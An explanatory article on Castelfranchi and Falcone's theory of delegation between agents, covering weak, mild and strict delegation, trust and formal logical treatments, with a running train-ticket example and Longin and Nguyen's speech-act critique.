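# Castelfranchi and Falcone's levels and kinds of task delegation

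## Delegation as relying on another agent within one's plan

Delegation usually means giving someone else a job or the authority to do it. In papers from the mid-1990s on, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, cognitive scientists at Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in Rome, defined the word more broadly and more exactly. By their definition, an agent delegates when it counts on another agent to carry out part of its plan, even if it makes no request and the other agent doesn't know. The agents can be people, organisations, computer programs or robots. Castelfranchi and Falcone sort delegations into kinds and levels, chiefly by how the two agents interact, how completely the first has specified the task, and who checks the work and decides when to act. They use this classification to try to work out how much an assistant may decide for itself.

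### Acting "on behalf of" a user

In the 1990s, Castelfranchi and Falcone both worked at the CNR's Institute of Psychology, in a group that combined artificial intelligence with the modelling of minds. Castelfranchi had come to cognitive science from linguistics and psychology. A biography for *Autonomy and Trust* (2006), a summer-school course the two taught, lists him as a professor at Siena and director of the CNR's Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies, where Falcone also works.

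When Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), a leading definition of a software agent was a program that performs tasks "on behalf of" someone. The phrase describes a relation between people, which the definition left unexplained. Castelfranchi and Falcone argued that the definition needed a theory of delegation to support it. They also wanted such a theory because they thought that an agent's autonomy should follow from the kind and level of delegation it has received, and that cooperation always links two complementary attitudes, one agent's delegation of a goal and another's adoption of it.

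Most designers of cooperating programs had started with an exchange of messages, in which one agent announces or requests a task and another bids for it or commits to it. Falcone and Castelfranchi (1999), in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, looked for more basic notions that would also cover cases where one agent relies on another without any such exchange. Castelfranchi (1997), in *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, had already defended starting from more basic notions to explain social life in general. He argued that cooperation, groups and organisations rest on the actions and minds of individuals, including their goals about one another, and he criticised accounts that treat a group as having a "shared mind".

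The theory of delegation took shape over about six years. A four-page first version, *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996), was presented at the 1995 conference of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence in Naples. *Levels of Help, Levels of Delegation and Agent Modeling* (1996) followed at an American workshop the next summer. In 1997, *"On behalf of ..": levels of help, levels of delegation and their conflicts* and then *Delegation Conflicts* examined conflicts between the agent that delegates and the agent that helps. The 1998 article is the main statement of the theory. The 1999 paper connects it with adjustable autonomy, the idea that an assistant's freedom should change with the situation. *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (2001) explains how the assistant, as well as its user, can adjust that freedom.

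In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000), Falcone and Castelfranchi study conflicts that come from an assistant trying to be useful or from a badly chosen delegation. They leave out helpers who pursue a private interest or have misunderstood what the other agent wants. From 1998 on, they developed their work on delegation together with their work on trust, which they set out at book length in *Trust Theory* (2010). In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) call trust the "mental counter-part of delegation", meaning the beliefs about another agent that underlie a decision to rely on it.

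### Goals, plans and the two roles

The definitions assume a simple model of action, which Falcone and Castelfranchi (2022) spell out in *Grounding Human Machine Interdependence Through Dependence and Trust Networks*. A goal is a state of the world that an agent wants to be true. An action has preconditions, which are the states that make it feasible, and results, which are the states it produces. A plan combines actions that together lead to a goal.

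Suppose Anna has to be at a meeting in Turin at 10:00. She plans to get a ticket, go to the station, take the train and walk to the meeting. She needs the ticket to board the train, and the train to reach the meeting. If she intends to buy the ticket herself, every action in the plan is hers. If she relies on her colleague Bruno to buy it, she has what Castelfranchi and Falcone call a multi-agent plan, in which more than one agent performs the actions. These agents need not all know the plan, so Bruno could buy the ticket without knowing about the meeting.

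When Anna includes one of Bruno's actions in her plan in this way, she is delegating under the informal definition. Agent A "needs or likes" an action of agent B and includes it in its own plan, so A has the goal that B perform it. Falcone and Castelfranchi call A the client and B the contractor. These commercial terms can mislead, because the contractor may not have agreed to anything.

The words "needs or likes" cover two situations. If only Bruno can use the company's travel account, Anna cannot get the ticket without him, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call strong dependence. If she could buy it herself but would rather spend the time preparing her talk, the dependence is weak. Falcone and Castelfranchi emphasize strong dependence when they discuss software. They expected programs to do more than take over dull chores, and to be most useful where the user lacks local and current knowledge,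 expertise, or the speed to react in time. In those cases the client often cannot say in detail what the contractor should do, which is a large part of why the theory leaves so much for the contractor to decide.

The counterpart of delegation on Bruno's side is adoption. An agent adopts a goal when it has that goal because, and for as long as, another agent has it. Suppose the Turin meeting is cancelled and Anna no longer wants to travel. If Bruno had adopted her goal, he no longer has a reason to buy the ticket once he learns of the change, and he drops the matter. If he was buying it only because his job is to buy tickets for everyone on the project, he may well go ahead. He acts the same way in both cases until the cancellation, but he adopts Anna's goal only in the first. Castelfranchi and Falcone note that the client sometimes has only a need and no plan for the contractor to join, as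 when Bruno sees that Anna has to be in Turin but she has not yet thought about how to get there.

### The task as a pair

What exactly does Anna delegate, the buying or the having of a ticket? Falcone and Castelfranchi answer that it is always both. Whoever delegates an action thereby delegates some result of it, and whoever delegates a result thereby delegates at least one action that produces it, even if the client has no idea which action that will be. They therefore define the object of delegation, the task, as a pair:

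τ = (α, g)

Here α is an action and g is the state of the world it should bring about. In the example, α is Bruno buying a ticket, and g is Anna having a ticket that gets her to Turin before 10:00.

The example also shows why the pair needs both α and g. Bruno could do the right kind of action by buying a ticket, but for an afternoon train, which leaves g false. He could also make g true in a way Anna hadn't thought of, such as giving her a ticket he had bought for himself and no longer needs. Whether he has then done what she delegated depends on how she specified α, and the theory allows her to leave it almost unspecified. In their 2022 article, Falcone and Castelfranchi still use the same pair and say explicitly that the action may remain undefined in advance.

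The result g is also distinct from the wider goal it serves. Anna wants the ticket so she can attend the meeting, but attending the meeting is not part of the task she delegates to Bruno. A contractor that considers the wider goal as well as g can sometimes help more than the client expected, but it can also interfere with the rest of the plan.

With the task defined, the authors introduce two operators:

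Delegates(A B τ)

Adopts(B A τ)

Delegates(A B τ) means that A delegates the task τ to B, and Adopts(B A τ) means that B adopts τ for A. Castelfranchi and Falcone count four parameters for Delegates, presumably because τ itself contains two. In the ticket example, the formulas become Delegates(Anna Bruno τ) and Adopts(Bruno Anna τ). The order of the names marks the direction of each relation, and neither formula implies the other. Delegation is also a meta-action, an action about another action, since its object is something that B is to do.

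### Delegation in one mind

Falcone and Castelfranchi define delegation by the beliefs, goals, intentions and commitments of the agents involved, and do not require an observable event such as an order, a request or a signature. In the most basic case, all of these mental states belong to one agent, and nothing passes between the two. They call this unilateral delegation. If Anna learns that Bruno is going to buy tickets for the whole project, crosses the purchase off her list and tells nobody, she has delegated the task to him. Adoption can also be one-sided. Bruno may notice that Anna has forgotten her ticket and buy one for her, while she doesn't know this and still intends to go to the ticket office.

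A drawback of this choice is that it provides no simple public test for delegation. Somebody who watches Bruno pay for a ticket cannot tell whether Anna was relying on him or whether he was acting for her sake. But the definition does explain what each of them will do next. If Anna has delegated, she will not buy a second ticket, and she will be in trouble if Bruno changes his mind. He has no particular reason to warn her if he does not know that she is counting on him.

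It also follows that a delegation can rest on a mistake. The 2022 article contains a formal distinction that makes the point clearly. Writing Pow(B, τ) for B's power to achieve the task, LoPow(A, τ) for A's lack of that power and Bel_A for what A believes, and leaving out time and context, Falcone and Castelfranchi define:

ObjDep(A, B, τ) = LoPow(A, τ) ∧ Pow(B, τ)

SubjDep_A(A, B, τ) = Bel_A(ObjDep(A, B, τ))

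A depends objectively on B if A lacks the power and B has it, whatever anyone thinks. A depends subjectively on B if A believes this is so. Anna acts on what she believes, so she can delegate to Bruno even if she is wrong about depending on him. She may think only he can get the ticket, though she could buy one from a machine at the station, and so rely on him unnecessarily. Or she may think he can get it when his access to the travel account has expired, in which case she may miss the meeting.

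The definition mainly concerns the client's mind and requires little of the contractor's. Castelfranchi and Falcone argue that only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, because trust consists of beliefs and serves something the agent wants. The trusted entity needs neither goals nor beliefs. Anna can delegate her waking-up to an alarm clock if she believes that it can ring at six and that it will. She needs the same two beliefs, about competence and disposition, to rely on Bruno, but for him the second concerns his willingness, and she must also believe that he will not abandon his intention. Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, accordingly treat reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust. The clock cannot adopt the task, however, since that would require having a goal because Anna has it, and a clock has no goals in this sense.

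This notion of delegation is much wider than a lawyer's or a manager's. In a later glossary entry, *What is Goal-Delegation*, Castelfranchi distinguishes it from an "institutional" notion, in which the client also empowers the contractor and passes on resources and some responsibility or duty. He regards his own notion as more basic and the institutional kind as adding further conditions to it.

### What the classification distinguishes

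Saying that Anna delegates the ticket to Bruno therefore leaves much unspecified, and the classification distinguishes delegations in several further ways. One is how Bruno comes to do the task. He might have done it anyway, Anna might have brought him to do it without asking, or he might have accepted her request. Delegations also differ in how much of the task she specifies, from the exact train and fare to nothing more than arriving on time. They differ in who decides when Bruno should act, who checks that the ticket is right, and whether he may pass the job to somebody else. Finally, the task he adopts may match the one she delegated, or he may do more, less or something different. These features can vary independently. With the same formal request, Anna may dictate the train, seat and price or leave them to Bruno, and in either case she may check the ticket herself or leave the checking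 to him. Although Bruno accepts the same request each time, these combinations give him different degrees of discretion, which is Castelfranchi and Falcone's word for his having some decision about the task delegated to him.

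## Weak, mild and strict delegation

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish weak, mild and strict delegation by the interaction between the client and the contractor. In weak delegation, the client does not influence the contractor. In mild delegation, the client does, and in strict delegation, the two reach an agreement. If Anna has no ticket on the morning of the meeting, whether Bruno has broken an obligation to her depends on the kind of delegation.

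### Counting on what Bruno does anyway

Suppose Bruno buys train tickets at the start of each month for all the trips in the team calendar. Nobody has made this his job, but he has the travel account. Anna has watched him do it for a year. Her Turin meeting is in the calendar, so she doesn't buy a ticket, and she says nothing to him about it.

Anna has delegated the ticket weakly. In their 1999 paper, Falcone and Castelfranchi set out six conditions for weak delegation. With Anna as A, Bruno as B and the ticket task as τ, they come to this:

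- (a) Anna has τ as a goal, both the buying and the ticket that results from it.
- (b) She believes that there is another agent, Bruno, with the power to achieve τ.
- (c) She believes that Bruno will achieve τ in time. Since Bruno has a mind, she also believes that he intends to.
- (d) She prefers to achieve τ through Bruno.
- (e) She has the goal of achieving τ through Bruno.
- (f) She has the goal of not achieving τ herself, and keeps it only as long as she keeps goal (e).

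"Prefers" in (d) is a technical term meaning that Anna believes she depends at least weakly on Bruno, either for the ticket itself or for some broader goal that includes it.

Conditions (a) to (d) make up Anna's trust in Bruno, which Falcone and Castelfranchi also call her "potential for relying on" him. Conditions (e) and (f) are her decision to rely on him. She could meet the first four and still buy her own ticket because the meeting matters so much that she wants to be certain. She would then trust Bruno without delegating to him. In their 2000 paper on trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that trust comes in degrees but the decision to delegate does not, since at some point Anna either relies on Bruno or doesn't. They add that the decision exposes her to a risk she could have avoided. If she doesn't buy her own ticket and Bruno forgets, she may miss the meeting.

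Removing the conditions one at a time shows what each contributes. Without (a), Anna may predict that Bruno will buy a ticket in her name, but the prediction plays no part in her plan because she has decided to drive. Without (c), she thinks he could buy it but has no reason to expect that he will, so she has to persuade him or go to the station. Condition (f) distinguishes relying on someone from forgetting, since a colleague who has not thought about tickets also has none but is not counting on anyone to buy one. Because (f) depends on (e), Anna holds off buying a ticket only as long as she plans to get it through Bruno. If she hears that he is on leave this month, she gives up that plan and can buy one herself, since she no longer has a reason to wait.

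None of the six conditions concerns what Bruno thinks about Anna. Falcone and Castelfranchi describe his action as "fully autonomous", and her part as passively waiting for it. He can skip a month or buy tickets only for himself without breaking any agreement with her. If a colleague told him that Anna was counting on him, it would be considerate to warn her of a change, but the delegation would still be weak because he would have learned of her reliance without accepting it.

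### Leaving the invitation by the printer

Now suppose Anna arranged the Turin meeting herself and it is not in the team calendar. She expects Bruno not to buy her a ticket unless he finds out about the trip, so condition (c) fails as things stand. She would rather not ask him, so she leaves the printed invitation beside the office printer, where he will see it when he collects the month's travel list. Bruno sees it, assumes that someone forgot to enter the trip and adds her name.

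In mild delegation, the client induces the contractor's action in order to rely on it, without a request or an agreement. In slides for a talk called *Delegation and mental states*, Troquard, Castelfranchi and colleagues list it between weak and strict delegation in the 1998 theory, then use a simpler division into passive and active delegation. In a short 2007 paper with the same title, which grew out of the same work, Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, including Castelfranchi, credit the passive and active notions to the 1998 article. In passive delegation, which is weak delegation under another name, the client only exploits something the contractor will do by itself. In active delegation, the client also acts to induce the contractor to do it.

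Active delegation is broader than mild delegation, however, because it also includes inducing someone through an order or request. In the slides' example of active delegation, Gabriela forces her flatmate to clean the bathroom, whereas in the passive case she merely expects the flatmate to clean it. Mild delegation is active delegation in which the client gives no order, makes no request and reaches no agreement.

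Lorini and colleagues write the two notions in a logic of action and belief, which makes the difference between them exact. Let φ be the result, Anna's having a ticket. Stit_B φ means that B sees to it that φ, and F means "at some future time". Bel_A and Pref_A stand for what A believes and what A wants. One long expression occurs in both definitions and is easier to read with a short name:

Auto = Stit_(all but A) F Stit_B φ

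Auto is true when the choices of everyone except A already guarantee that B will bring about φ, whatever A does now. The definitions then become:

PassiveDel(A, B, φ) = Pref_A F Stit_B φ ∧ ¬Bel_A φ ∧ ¬Bel_A ¬Auto

ActiveDel(A, B, φ) = Pref_A F Stit_B φ ∧ ¬Bel_A φ ∧ Bel_A ¬Auto ∧ ¬Bel_A F Stit_(all but B) φ

The definitions of passive and active delegation begin with the same two clauses: Anna wants Bruno to bring it about that she has a ticket, and she does not believe she already has one. The definitions differ over Auto. In passive delegation, Anna does not rule out that Bruno will get the ticket without her doing anything, while in active delegation she believes that this is not guaranteed. She therefore can't delegate the same result to Bruno both passively and actively at once. The last clause of the active definition adds that she does not believe the ticket will come without Bruno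 doing anything. If she were sure that the conference organisers would send her a ticket whatever she did, she could not be actively delegating it to Bruno.

For Lorini and colleagues, an agent intends a result when it wants the result, does not believe that it already holds, and believes that others will not secure it without the agent's intervention, so nobody can intend the sun to rise. It follows as a theorem that the client intends the contractor to act in active delegation, because its disbelief in Auto is exactly the belief that its own intervention is needed. In passive delegation, the client wants the contractor to act but does not intend it. When Bruno works from the calendar, Anna wants him to buy her ticket much as she might want good weather for the journey.

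The formulas do not quite capture the informal notions. Passive delegation requires less than condition (c) of the 1999 paper, because Anna need only think it possible that Bruno will buy the ticket. If she wants a ticket from him and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that he will provide it, she counts as delegating to him, though that chance would hardly stop her from buying one herself. The active definition describes the client's state of mind before the client has influenced anyone. As Lorini and colleagues explain, the client has either decided how to induce the contractor or is at least convinced that it must do something. Anna could meet this definition while the invitation is still in her bag, but mild delegation requires her to put it by the printer.

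Once Anna sees that Bruno has read the invitation, she can come to believe that he will buy the ticket in time. From then on, she expects the same of him as in weak delegation and waits in the same way. The two cases differ in how Bruno came to have his intention. *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* separates weak social action, which is based on beliefs about other agents' minds, from strong social action, which is based on goals about their minds and actions. Leaving the invitation is strong social action, because Anna is trying to change what Bruno thinks and does. Bruno need not know this, and he may believe that he found the invitation by chance.

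### The agreement

In strict delegation, as Falcone and Castelfranchi define it, the contractor adopts the client's task in response to a request or order, knows that the client is relying on it, and accepts. For example, Anna asks Bruno to get her a ticket that will bring her to Turin before 10:00, and he says that he will.

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe the situation before and after the agreement separately. Before it, there is only a "potential for request of contract", which has four parts: Anna has the goal τ, she believes that Bruno has the power to achieve it, she prefers to achieve it through him, and Bruno believes that he has the power. These don't include Anna's belief that Bruno will do it. She needs that belief before she can decide to rely on him in weak delegation, but in strict delegation she may ask him because she doesn't yet have it, and his answer can give it to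 her.

After the agreement, the paper lists ten things that Anna and Bruno mutually believe. A mutual belief is one that both hold, that each believes the other holds, that each believes the other believes them to hold, and so on. The four facts from before the agreement are now mutual in this sense, and six more join them:

- Anna believes that Bruno will achieve τ in time.
- She has the goal of achieving it through him.
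- She has the goal of not achieving it herself.
- Bruno is socially committed to Anna to achieve τ for her.
- He believes that τ is a goal of hers.
- He intends to achieve it for her.

The third of these is slightly odd. In weak delegation, Anna's goal of not buying the ticket depends on her goal of getting it through Bruno. In the strict list, the same letter, (e), refers to her belief that he will deliver, so her goal of not buying depends on that belief instead. This looks like a slip made when the conditions were relettered, but the second version is also reasonable, because if Anna stops believing that Bruno will deliver, she has good reason to look for a ticket herself.

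A more serious consequence arises when someone agrees insincerely. Suppose Bruno says yes but does not intend to buy the ticket. He then does not believe that he intends to, so the last item is not a mutual belief and, strictly by the definition, there is no contract. Yet most people would say that he has given his word and is bound by it. The definition works best for agents who mean what they agree to, which suits a theory of cooperation but fits badly with the cases in which commitments matter most.

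Strict delegation differs from weak delegation because it involves social commitment. In weak delegation, Anna may be just as certain of Bruno's intention, but he formed it independently and may drop it without consulting her. In strict delegation, he commits himself to her by accepting her request. Anna, as the client, also makes a commitment to Bruno, the contractor. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that a contractor is "entitled" to a task when both agents know that the client is committed not to oppose the contractor's pursuit of it or be astonished by it. If Bruno comes back with the ticket and Anna protests that he had no business buying it, he has grounds for complaint against her.

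Strict adoption is the same relation from Bruno's side. It requires the agent receiving the help to know about the adoption and accept it, just as strict delegation requires the contractor to know about the reliance and accept it. Neither can exist without the other. Suppose Bruno reads Anna's request, decides to buy the ticket and replies that he will, but the reply never reaches her. He has adopted her goal, but Anna does not know it and may well buy a ticket herself. Because she does not believe that he will deliver, they lack the mutual beliefs that both strict delegation and strict adoption require. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore treat the two as facets of one social relation, which they call "delegation-adoption" or "contract". The agents often negotiate before they reach it. The contractor may also initiate it. If Bruno offers to get the ticket and Anna gladly accepts, they can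 end up with the same ten mutual beliefs, although the definition refers to her request.

### What Anna can complain about

| | Weak | Mild | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client does | Leaves the contractor alone and does not do the task itself | Influences the contractor, then waits | Requests or orders the task and receives an acceptance |
| What the contractor has to know | Nothing about the client | Nothing about the client's purpose | That the client wants the task done and is relying on it |
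| Who has a commitment | Neither agent | Neither agent | The contractor, to achieve the task; the client, not to oppose it |
| What the client can complain of if the ticket is missing | Its own wrong prediction | Its own failed attempt at influence | The contractor's broken commitment |

In the mild case, Anna might still be annoyed and call Bruno unhelpful if he saw the invitation, realised that she needed a ticket and did nothing. But she would have the same reason to be annoyed if she had left the invitation there by accident, without delegating anything. Only in the strict case can she say that he failed to do something he had agreed to do for her.

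### Cases on the border

The three kinds are easy to tell apart in the examples so far because Anna either says nothing, hides her purpose or asks outright. But she might also stand next to Bruno while he fills in the monthly order and remark that she still has no way of getting to Turin, when both of them know why she says it. In *Delegation as a communicative act*, Longin and Nguyen require that the client intend to communicate to the contractor that it is relying on the contractor's action. They would not count silent reliance as delegation at all, but their condition helps to classify Anna's remark. The remark meets the condition because it is supposed to work by making Bruno see what she wants from him, whereas the invitation by the printer works just as well if he never guesses why it is there.

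An open hint of this kind therefore works as a request, though it isn't phrased as one. If Bruno replies that he'll put her on the list, or nods and both take the nod as a yes, they have a contract. If he goes on typing, they both know what she wants but he hasn't agreed to anything, so this isn't strict delegation. Whether it counts as mild delegation depends on how literally one takes the condition that mild delegation involves no request.

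A request can also go unanswered. Anna emails Bruno, he does not reply, and she does not follow up because he has always done what colleagues ask. The delegation is neither weak nor mild, because she has made a request, and it is not strict, because he has not accepted. The classification has no name for this common case. It is best described as an attempted contract that is still pending, combined with Anna's own decision to rely on Bruno in the meantime, with all the beliefs and goals in (a) to (f). If he never read the email, she cannot accuse him of breaking his word. For Longin and Nguyen, the same email could be a complete act of delegation. They allow for delegation with an option of refusal but do not require acceptance. Their conditions concern the client's intentions and authority and what the contractor was previously permitted to do.

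Falcone and Castelfranchi group orders with requests, as two ways of starting a strict delegation. Longin and Nguyen treat them separately, because an order leaves no option to refuse and creates an obligation. In their example, a company president sends an employee to represent the company at a meeting with journalists. If Anna were Bruno's manager and told him to buy the ticket, he would be under an obligation as soon as he received the order, even if he said nothing and privately decided to ignore it. Under the 1999 definition they would still have no contract, because he does not intend to achieve the task for her. She could accuse him of disobeying her, but not of breaking an agreement.

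A standing role complicates the weak case. Suppose the company appoints Bruno as travel officer, responsible for buying tickets for every trip in the calendar. Anna still says nothing to him, and her beliefs and goals are the same as when he bought the tickets out of habit. But the company has now institutionally delegated the task to him. Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, notes that the responsibility handed over in such a delegation may have belonged to the client or to the group or organisation. Here it belonged to the company, and Anna relies weakly on the result of the company's delegation. If the ticket is missing, she can complain that Bruno has neglected his job, even though he never made an agreement with her.

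The company could go further and make Bruno answerable to each colleague individually, with everyone's knowledge. Anna would then have something close to a contract without having asked for anything. The arrangement would still not meet the 1999 definition until Bruno looked at the calendar, because until then he would have no belief about her trip, so the two could not have a mutual belief about it.

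None of the definitions requires the client to be honest. Suppose Anna attaches a forged note to the invitation, saying that the director wants her in Turin. She has induced Bruno's action without asking him and relies on it, so this too is mild delegation. Deception can also lead to a contract. If she gets Bruno's promise by pretending that the ticket machines are broken, he may still accept sincerely, and she may still prefer to get the ticket through him, if only to save herself the walk. All ten mutual beliefs can hold, although Bruno is then the one with a grievance. The terms weak, mild and strict describe how a client comes to have someone's action in its plan, not whether it got that action fairly.

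Some kinds of delegation are not possible with machines. Anna's reliance on her alarm clock can still be weak delegation, because when the contractor has no mind, condition (c) requires only the belief that it will do the task. Castelfranchi and Falcone also call this trust, but Biccheri, Borgo and Ferrario, from the same research institute, write in *On the Relation of Instrumental Dependence* that it is unclear whether trust, as a trait of human relationships, can be directed at artefacts. If it cannot, conditions (a) to (d) need another name when the contractor is a clock, though Anna still depends on the clock to wake her.

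Setting the clock for an unusual hour resembles mild delegation, since Anna causes behaviour that would not otherwise have occurred. The logic of Lorini and colleagues does not cover this case, because every agent in that logic has beliefs and preferences. Calling it mild delegation stretches "inducing an action" to mean merely operating a device. Strict delegation is impossible because a clock cannot believe that Anna is relying on it, so it cannot share a mutual belief or make a commitment. Nor can a ticket machine that displays "order accepted", although the railway company that runs it may well have a commitment to her.

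### Interaction and freedom of action

From weak through mild to strict delegation, the interaction becomes stronger, and Bruno becomes less free to drop the task. He can abandon his monthly habit whenever he likes, but once he has agreed to get Anna's ticket, he can't properly back out without her consent. Stricter delegation doesn't necessarily make him less free in how he gets the ticket. In the abstract of their 2001 article on adjustable autonomy, Falcone and Castelfranchi list four separate influences on the contractor's autonomy: the strength of the delegation with respect to interaction, its openness (how much of the task the client leaves unspecified), the contractor's freedom to reopen negotiation, and the degree and kind of control. A strict delegation can therefore let Bruno decide almost everything about the purchase, or leave him only to carry it out.

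Weak delegation shows the same independence in the opposite case. Bruno has always bought second-class tickets for the 6:40, and Anna may have planned her morning around that train. Her plan specifies the task completely, but it does not bind Bruno because she has asked him for nothing. He may put her on the 7:15 this month because it is cheaper. He already had this freedom to choose the train and did not get it from Anna.

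## Whether delegation requires a request

Bruno's freedom in this last case raises doubt about whether "delegation" is the right word. Anna has asked him for nothing and given him nothing, so it may seem more accurate to say that she is merely counting on him. Castelfranchi and Falcone use the word more broadly, defining delegation as including another agent's action in one's own plan and relying on it. An agent can do this without telling the other agent, so they conclude that delegation doesn't require a request. Their critics accept that people rely on each other silently, but reject the definition because they think relying on someone is only one part of delegating to them.

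### Delegation as a state of mind

Lorini and colleagues support the broad definition by expressing it in a logic of beliefs, preferences, time and choices. They object that most earlier formal accounts of delegation left out mental states, and they call delegation "intrinsically an intentional notion". Their logic has no symbol for a request, a permission or an obligation, so whether Anna is delegating depends only on what she believes and wants.

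The Stit operator, short for "sees to it that", connects these attitudes with action. The logic represents time as a tree, with one past and many possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree. An agent's choice at any moment excludes some histories, and the agent sees to it that φ if φ holds on every history that remains.

Suppose Bruno can press "buy" or close the booking page, while Anna can stay at her desk or leave for the station. If he presses "buy" and the order goes through whether or not she leaves, he sees to it that the order goes through. If she also has to confirm the order from her desk, he cannot see to it alone, but they can do so together, because a group's choice leaves open only the histories that every member's choice leaves open. The logic assumes that agents choose independently, so Anna's choice at a given moment cannot remove any option Bruno has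 at that moment.

Lorini and colleagues use the operator to write out their three conditions for intending a result:

Int_A φ = Pref_A Fφ ∧ ¬Bel_A φ ∧ Bel_A ¬Stit_(all but A) Fφ

Replacing φ with Stit_B φ gives the conditions for Anna to intend that Bruno act. The last clause then becomes Bel_A ¬Auto, which means that Anna believes the others' choices do not yet guarantee that Bruno will get her the ticket.

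Active delegation includes this belief and passive delegation excludes it, which gives two theorems:

PassiveDel(A, B, φ) → ¬Int_A φ ∧ ¬Int_A Stit_B φ

ActiveDel(A, B, φ) → Int_A Stit_B φ

The proof of the second also uses ¬Bel_A φ, because if Anna does not believe that she has a ticket, she cannot believe that Bruno is seeing to it that she has one. The proof does not use the remaining clause of the active definition, that she is not sure she will get a ticket without Bruno doing anything.

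By the first theorem, Anna does not intend to have a ticket when she delegates passively, even though she plans to travel with the ticket. In this logic, she intends a result only if she thinks it requires her own intervention, meaning that the others' choices do not guarantee it. If she believed that their choices did not guarantee her a ticket, she would also have to believe that they did not guarantee her one from Bruno, and passive delegation excludes that belief.

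The theorems show that the broad notion of delegation divides clearly into cases where the client intends the contractor's action and cases where the client only wants it. They do not show that both kinds of case are always delegation. The active formula also requires no act from Anna, so it can be true of her even if she never puts the invitation by the printer.

This is hard to fix by adding a clause about Anna's action. The obvious candidate, Stit_A F Stit_B φ, means that her present choice guarantees that Bruno will later see to it that φ. This fits a client who forces the contractor to act, but it is too strong for a request, which Bruno can refuse. The logic cannot represent an agreement either. Suppose Anna asks, Bruno promises, and she now believes that he will buy the ticket whatever she does next. She satisfies the passive formula, just as she did when she counted on his monthly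 habit. Unlike the habit, the promise puts Bruno under an obligation to her, which the logic cannot express.

The passive formula also includes cases that even the broad definition should exclude. According to one axiom of the logic, an agent prefers whatever it believes, because the futures it prefers must be among those it considers possible. Suppose Anna is certain that Bruno will enrol her in a Friday training course whatever she does, and she would like to avoid it. The axiom implies that she "prefers" that he enrol her. She does not believe that he has done so yet, so the formula implies that she is delegating her enrolment to him. She is not delegating it under the conditions that Falcone and Castelfranchi set out in 1999, because enrolment is not one of her goals.

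A similar problem arises with results that are already settled. If φ holds on every history that is still open, it holds whatever anyone chooses, so everyone counts as seeing to it. Once Anna has a ticket from the conference organisers, Bruno also "sees to it" that she has one. The problem disappears if φ stands for the purchase itself, which still depends on Bruno's choice when he makes it. A better logic could correct these faults in the formulas without giving up the idea that reliance is enough for delegation.

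### Delegation as a communicative act

Longin and Nguyen reject that idea, although they also begin with the client's beliefs and intentions. They draw on speech act theory, which studies what people do by saying things and the conditions under which they succeed. Someone who makes a sincere promise, for example, must intend to do what they promise. Longin and Nguyen look for the corresponding conditions for delegating, which they classify as a directive, an act meant to get the hearer to do something. Applied to Anna and Bruno, their conditions for delegation by request are as follows:

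- **A.** Anna intends that Bruno will perform the action so that her goal will be achieved.
- **B.** She thinks it possible that he will perform it.
- **C.** She intends to communicate to him that she is relying on him to perform it.
- **D.** She intends to communicate to him that he has permission to perform it.
- **E.** She has the power and authority to give him that permission.
- **F.** Before she delegates, he is forbidden to perform the action.

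A and B describe reliance, and B follows from A because a rational agent cannot intend what it thinks is impossible. C makes the act a directive. D and E also apply when someone merely permits or authorises an action, but a person can permit an action without wanting it done. F is meant to distinguish delegation from an ordinary request, which need not change what the hearer may do.

In Longin and Nguyen's example, a man believes his car is damaged and asks a mechanic to repair it. As the owner, he can give the mechanic the right to work on the car, and the mechanic had no such right before the request. The request grants this right under what Longin and Nguyen call a constitutive rule, a shared rule by which one act counts as another. Here, when an owner says certain words, that counts as giving permission.

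Delegation by order keeps conditions A to C but replaces D to F. Anna must intend to communicate that Bruno now has an obligation to act (D′), she must have the power and authority to oblige him (E′), and he must not already have that obligation (F′).

Longin and Nguyen also write both kinds of delegation as formulas. With α for Bruno's action and β for what Anna does to delegate it, such as asking him, delegation by request is:

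ReqDel(A, B, α, β) = Do_A:β ∧ Rely(A, B, α) ∧ CommInt(A, B, Rely(A, B, α) ∧ Perm_B(α), β) ∧ Power_A(Perm_B(α), β) ∧ Forbid_B(α)

The first part requires that Anna does β, so a client who only intends to ask does not count as delegating. CommInt expresses conditions C and D. By doing β, Anna intends Bruno to believe that she wants him to believe both that she is relying on him and that he has permission. The Power clause requires that she can do β and that the permission will hold afterwards. The formula for an order replaces the permission with an obligation, and the earlier prohibition with the absence of an earlier obligation.

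The formal version of reliance includes less than the informal one. Rely(A, B, α) means only that Anna has chosen the goal that Bruno perform α at the next moment. It leaves out the result she wants from the action and any delay between the request and the purchase. Castelfranchi and Falcone's weak delegation includes the result, her trust in Bruno and her decision not to buy the ticket herself. Longin and Nguyen add communication and permission to a simpler idea of reliance than this.

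Longin and Nguyen's first of two criticisms is that Castelfranchi and Falcone recognise that delegation can be based on a request or order but leave the communication implicit, and so overlook that delegation is a communicative act. They are right that the 1999 definition of strict delegation does not analyse the request itself. It lists what Anna and Bruno mutually believe once they have agreed, not what Anna has to do to make a request. But Castelfranchi and Falcone deliberately leave communication out of weak delegation in their broad theory, and Longin and Nguyen do little to show that this is a mistake. They say that reliance need not involve communication and that delegation does, but whether delegation does is the point in dispute.

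Their second criticism, that the theory misses what the client presupposes, is stronger because none of the ten mutual beliefs in the 1999 definition concerns permission or authority. Suppose Anna asks Bruno to charge her ticket to the director's personal account, which neither of them has any right to use, and he agrees. They can share all ten mutual beliefs, so they have a contract in Falcone and Castelfranchi's sense. For Longin and Nguyen, Anna has delegated nothing, because condition E fails. A company can't use the definition of strict delegation to determine whether Bruno had authority to make the payment, and needs to check condition E.

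### Asking for something already permitted

Condition F causes problems in more ordinary cases. Suppose Anna asks Bruno to buy her train ticket from a ticket machine with his own money, promises to pay him back, and he agrees. Anyone may buy a train ticket, so he was free to do this before she asked. F therefore fails, and by Longin and Nguyen's definition she has not delegated the purchase by request. If she instead gives him her bank card to pay with, F holds, because he may not use her card without her permission. The method of payment does not seem relevant to whether she has delegated the task.

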